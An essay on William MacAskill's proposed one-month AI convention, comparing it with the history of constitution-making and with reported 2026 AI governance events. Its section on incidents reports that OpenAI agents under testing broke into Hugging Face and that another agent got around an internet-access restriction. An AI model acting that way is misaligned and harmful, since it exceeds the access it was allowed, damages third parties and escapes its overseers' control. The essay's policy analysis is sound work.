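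Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of it runs about ten times as many systems of the same ability as it did a year before. AI research effort could therefore grow 25-fold a year. If people and AI systems did equal amounts of research one year, the combined total would be about thirteen times as large the next. More research effort does not bring a proportional amount of new technology, though, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect smaller gains in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

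The problems they foresee include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, a race for resources in space, and the treatment of digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. Some of these look like matters for ordinary regulation, but others are constitutional questions because they concern who holds power and who counts as a member of the community.

People would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks". An external deadline of this kind would affect calm people as much as frightened ones.

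### MacAskill's convention

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a convention to deal with these decisions. He first published the plan on 26 January 2026, according to Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*, and he presents it as a rough sketch that he doesn't currently plan to develop. It has four steps:

1. Define a threshold that marks the start of the "intelligence explosion". AI tests, investment figures and economic indicators would serve as guidelines, but a panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed it.
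2. The United States promises in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when that happens.
3. During that month it holds a convention. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggression, such as stealing model weights (the files that make up a trained AI system).
4. The convention drafts a series of treaties.

The treaties would cover limits on AI development, spending on safety, and how widely the most powerful systems should spread. They would also cover new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, the rights of digital beings, and ways to protect democracy and people's incomes once human labour is obsolete. MacAskill also wants the agenda to leave room for issues nobody has thought of yet.

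The threshold has to come before AI is seriously dangerous and before any country is far more powerful than the rest, but late enough that politicians can see what is happening and AI can help the delegates think. There may be no such moment, because the evidence might convince politicians only after one country has pulled far ahead.

MacAskill thinks a definite starting point would make it easier for politicians and the public to act on an otherwise gradual change. A one-month pause might also lead to a longer one, or to an agreement to delay particular decisions.

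| Objection | MacAskill's reply |
|---|---|
| The League of Nations and the UN had little power, and this could go the same way | Narrower treaties have done better, such as those on nuclear proliferation, the ozone layer, trade and chemical weapons |
| The leading country would rather race ahead | Pausing lowers the risk of theft, supply cut-offs and pre-emptive attack, and its leaders may fear the upheaval too |
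| Leaders who see the explosion coming will act anyway, and others won't pause | Advocates can make it more likely that leaders see it coming |
| The United States will soon be too strong for any treaty to bind it | It may comply by choice, and the treaties could turn further AI development into an international project |
| The plan is useless if the change takes days or weeks | That is very unlikely, and countries could agree on terms beforehand so that the pause starts at once |
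| Rivals get an extra month to catch up or steal | The leader will probably be more than a month ahead, and rivals gain more by joining |

He thinks the most compelling alternative is to regulate each issue as soon as possible. But he argues that regulators acting that early would lack the AI advice, clearer view of events and wider public attention that a later convention would have.

Another writer argued on the same online forum in 2025 that AI presents a "constitutional moment", when a society has to renegotiate its basic norms and institutions. The reasons resemble MacAskill's: AI could change many parts of life quickly and weaken ordinary people's power by making their labour less necessary. But this writer expects the renegotiation to take years, decades or longer, and would be extremely surprised if AI could match human experts at every intellectual task by 2030. On this view, the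 urgent job is to keep a long and varied discussion possible. The two positions are compatible if MacAskill's month produces only interim rules, but much harder to reconcile if those rules are final.

### Who would convene, select, ratify and enforce

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would be the convener, but the expert panel would choose the date. This guards against a president who would never admit that the moment had come. It also gives companies and governments a strong reason to try to influence the panel, since its decision could halt some of the world's most valuable businesses. MacAskill does not specify who would appoint the panel.

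Conveners have usually called assemblies because they needed something. Louis XVI needed money, and the Allies needed a West German state. MacAskill's plan works best if the United States has a comfortable lead, because only then can it pause without falling behind. But with that lead, it also has less need for anyone else's agreement.

Governments would select the delegates, and a country that kept training would get no seat. This upstream constraint is easier to enforce than most if inspectors can tell whether a country has paused. But if the countries whose restraint matters most keep training, it excludes them.

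MacAskill's outline doesn't cover ratification. In the United States a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block one. The Senate could easily take longer than the convention, and by then the pause would be over. Governments could apply the drafts provisionally, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. That agreement took effect in 1948 and was meant to last until an international trade organisation took over, but the US Congress never approved the organisation, and the agreement governed much of world trade until 1995. An interim text can work for a long time, but anyone drafting one in a hurry should assume that it might last.

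The plan's greatest weakness is enforcement. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development with most of its lead intact. A deadline tends to favour the side that would lose least if the talks failed, so a one-month limit would strengthen the United States, which was already the strongest country. The other delegates would have more leverage if the pause continued until they reached an agreement. The French deputies used this method in June 1789, when they authorised taxes only for as long as they sat. The United States would probably refuse an open-ended pause because it would give the other delegates that leverage.

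### One month of drafting

A month is shorter than the five weeks Norway's assembly took in 1814, and far shorter than the roughly sixteen months that constitutions take on average. The international agreements MacAskill cites also took more than a month.

| Agreement | Negotiations | In force |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Seven weeks of great-power talks in 1944, then a two-month conference in 1945 | 1945 |
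| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | About three years | 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | About nine months, after a framework treaty in 1985 | 1989 |
| Agreement creating the World Trade Organization | More than seven years | 1995 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | More than a decade | 1997 |

Each of the four later agreements also dealt with a single field, while MacAskill's convention would have about ten.

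He suggests that much of the work would happen beforehand, since he claims that most of a new country's constitution is often drafted well before its convention. The UN Charter fits this pattern, as the great powers had written most of it before delegates from fifty countries met in San Francisco. Smaller countries objected unsuccessfully to the veto that the great powers had given themselves, but they won other changes, including an explicit right of self-defence.

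The constitutional record only partly supports MacAskill. Norway, West Germany and Kenya all had useful drafts ready, but in Iraq and Nepal the parties left the most divisive questions until the end. Preparation saves the most time on matters people already agree about. It can't help much with problems nobody has foreseen, which are one of his reasons for holding a convention.

### Five predictions

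If a fast transition does bring a crisis, the history of constitution-making suggests the following.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People accept costly limits on AI after visible incidents more than after warnings | Costly limits adopted in a quiet period |
| A limit that no outsider can enforce lapses once it becomes expensive | Someone keeping to such a limit for a long time at real cost |
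| When time is short, most of the agreement comes from a text that somebody wrote earlier | Negotiators producing something largely new under pressure |
| Resolve weakens within months unless something binding has passed | Limits growing stricter long after the incident |
| Parties without a seat get worse terms | An agreement that leaves absent parties better off |

These predictions deserve at most moderate confidence, because they are based on cases involving states, and often on only a handful of cases. The events of 2026 are an early but weak test, because it is too soon to tell whether most of the decisions made that year will last.

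### Did action follow incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained that September in *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access. Within days, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI.

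This sequence fits the prediction, but several steps came before the attack. In May the United States and China had resumed official talks on AI for the first time since 2024, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) attributes that order to concern about cybersecurity.

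The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of leading AI companies is a more doubtful case. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links increased pressure from federal agencies to the summer's breaches. But Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

The clearest counterexample is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU adopted in 2024. The law places real costs on companies, and no AI disaster preceded it. It is an ordinary statute passed by institutions that already had the authority to pass it, so it resembles Sweden's calm reform more than a founding in a crisis.

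Incidents also don't reliably produce strong limits. Crowell & Moring describe the White House moving towards lighter regulation with the September accord while concern about safety was rising. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that he expects deadly mistakes with military AI to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He may be right that it would take a catastrophe, but even that might leave the old AI rules in place, just as regime changes often leave the old constitution in place.

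### Promises without an enforcer

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped the promise in February 2026, as the newsletter Transformer reported that month in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

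This fits the prediction. It is also the closest thing to a test of MacAskill's plan, which depends on the United States promising, well before the event, to pause. Anthropic's promise lasted less than two and a half years. A law or treaty would be harder to drop than a company policy, but a government that feared falling behind would have the same reason to try.

OpenAI's pauses count against the prediction. No outsider ordered them, and they involved a sacrifice, because OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in September. Anthropic had given up a general promise to pause, but when it had a specific reason that summer, it too paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

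These pauses show that companies will accept short, expensive limits without an enforcer, at least when they face bad publicity and possible legal action. They are weaker evidence about lasting limits, because each company decided for itself when it was safe to start again. OpenAI resumed its paused training run on 28 August and began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. Its safeguards may well have improved in the meantime, but if they had not, outsiders could not have stopped the company, just as nobody could stop the French deputies from waiving their own rule against haste.

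The White House accord is a better test because its commitments have no end date. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, use an outside auditor, and have a committee of each company's board follow up on problems. The accord is one page long and has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called the arrangement self-policing, according to the Associated Press.

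On 3 December 2026 officials and the companies met and set dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company would hire its auditor by 31 December, have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have its board committee meet by that same January date. So two months after the signing, a limit with no enforcer had become more specific, the opposite of what the prediction implies.

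The companies have given up little so far, though. Hiring an auditor is cheap for firms of this size, and all the dates were still in the future when the companies agreed to them. A harder test would come if an auditor found a serious fault in a profitable model just before its release.

The accord could also become enforceable later. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in November that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A court might then hold a company to those commitments in a lawsuit. According to Baker Botts, a federal task force is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies.

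### Washington, Beijing and the missing text

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims included sharing ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

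After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a broader remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two governments could disagree in good faith about what they promised, since neither has published a text that defines a "major" military action.

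The reported agreement somewhat supports the prediction about prepared texts. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version extends this to other military decisions, which is much easier than inventing a new principle at a summit. The companies also signed the White House accord on the day they discussed it, so somebody must have written it beforehand.

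A prepared text still needs a powerful sponsor. MacAskill's plan had been public for ten months by the Shenzhen meeting, and there is no sign that any government has taken it up. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. The United States, which MacAskill would make the convener, therefore seems unlikely to want the job. But Trump was open to some cooperation, since Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

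On 29 September Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". If Congress later passes a law in a hurry, that definition could decide which systems the law covers.

### Fading resolve and absent parties

By December, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, officials were still setting new dates. This is weak evidence against the idea that resolve fades within months. But further incidents in September renewed the alarm, so 2026 has not had a long quiet period in which resolve could fade. In Iceland, the economy was recovering while politicians delayed the constitution. A comparable test for AI would be a year when there were no serious incidents and the companies' commitments conflicted with something profitable.

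The accord also shows that the prediction about absent parties is too broad. Baker Botts observed that the accord's controls do not appear to apply to the rest of the AI industry. Companies that stayed outside avoided the duties and can still compete with the signatories. The Sunni Arabs in Iraq and the Madhesis in Nepal lost by being absent because the resulting constitutions governed them anyway. So absence hurts a party when an agreement binds outsiders or divides up something they want, but it can be an advantage when the agreement only places duties on those who sign. MacAskill's treaties would restrict AI development and also divide up resources in space, so a country might stay away to avoid the restrictions and then find that others had claimed the resources.

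### Companies as founders

Unlike most framers of constitutions, AI companies own what they are trying to limit, and they know more about their systems than the governments that convene them. IANS describes the US as increasingly dependent on private firms to assess and control powerful AI. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and a committee of the company's board reads the auditor's reports.

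The nearest constitutional case to self-dealing by AI companies may be Napoleon's senate, whose self-serving draft of 1814 failed because it angered the public. The public would find AI companies' self-dealing harder to recognise, because the important choices may lie in technical details that few outsiders understand.

Unlike the French deputies, companies cannot claim to speak for the nation, so in this respect their position is weaker than a constituent assembly's. An elected legislature cannot easily overrule a body that people accept as speaking for the nation, but it can override a company's promises with an ordinary law. As long as governments keep this power and are willing to use it, companies' decisions are a form of private regulation and not yet a founding.

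### Decisions that may be harder to reverse

Half of all national constitutions end within about nineteen years, and governments amend many of the others. Bad constitutions often end because rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. In 1789 Louis XVI backed down partly because his soldiers might not have fired on the crowd. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a government might no longer need that cooperation, and a bad settlement could last much longer than constitutions typically have.

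In the record, a poor process has sometimes led to a decent result. Japan's and Norway's constitutions did well partly because later politicians could reinterpret or amend them. This is less reassuring for a fast AI transition, because if a decision hands permanent control to one group, nobody else may get the chance to correct it.

According to the interview summary *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill compares the task with the US Constitutional Convention, which he thinks left room for experiment by locking in a way of deliberating instead of a particular outcome. This is sensible advice, but rules of procedure also favor some parties over others. The equal vote for each state began as a shortcut in 1774 and still shapes the Senate.

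Some AI decisions would be easier to reverse than a constitution. A company can change a model's instructions in a day, and a country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. Drafters with little time could therefore first sort decisions by how easy they are to reverse, then postpone the irreversible ones.

### Help from AI, and the lack of a crisis

AI advisers, which no past constituent assembly had, could check a draft for dangerous combinations, such as the two Weimar articles that let the president threaten parliament with dissolution. They could also explain technical questions to every delegate in any language. MacAskill wants the convention to meet late partly for this reason.

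How much time this would save depends on which parts of the process are slow. Suppose a drafting process lasts sixteen months, with four spent on research and writing and twelve on consultation, bargaining and votes. If AI makes the research and writing ten times faster, the process still takes 12.4 months. To finish in one month, the delegates would also have to consult, bargain and vote about twenty times faster. In Iraq and Nepal, the parties mostly understood their options and disagreed about who should have power. AI could help in such disputes by finding compromises nobody had noticed, but it couldn't make the parties trust one another. Delegates would also have reason to distrust advice about limiting AI companies if it came from those companies' systems.

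A fast transition also might not feel like a crisis. Constitutional crises brought hunger, defeat or collapse, which people could hardly ignore. Rapid progress in AI could bring better medicine and rising incomes for many people while power shifted to a few. According to Elster's second paradox, such a society would have trouble finding the will for major changes, even though it had important decisions to make. Its leaders might feel enthusiasm or pridefulness rather than fear, and those emotions can also distort judgement.

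### If the transition is slow

All of this matters much less if AI changes society gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a very capable technology takes decades to transform an economy, as electricity did with factories, because organisations have to find uses for it, change how they work and satisfy safety rules. On this view, growth in the number of AI researchers is a poor guide to how quickly society will have to make decisions, because most of the delay comes after the research.

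Sceptics can accept that AI systems will keep improving quickly and still expect legislatures, courts and ordinary treaties to have time to respond. The events of 2026 don't settle whether they are right. OpenAI's agents did real damage before anyone had rules for them, which suggests that some problems will arise faster than institutions can respond. But existing companies, agencies and governments handled the aftermath, however imperfectly, without anyone having to found new ones.

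MacAskill accepts that ordinary politics could manage a slow transition, and thinks little would be lost by calling a convention anyway. A reader of his proposal disagreed, worrying that people might neglect the dangers of gradual progress while waiting for an intelligence explosion that never came. The panel might also declare an explosion too early because AI had passed some test. The reader also suspected that governments that don't believe in an explosion might make generous promises because they expect never to have to keep them.

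That last possibility could help get a plan adopted. The Polish Communists agreed to a free Senate election partly because they misjudged how it would turn out. But a government that signs because it expects the threshold never to be reached will have a strong reason to back out if it is.
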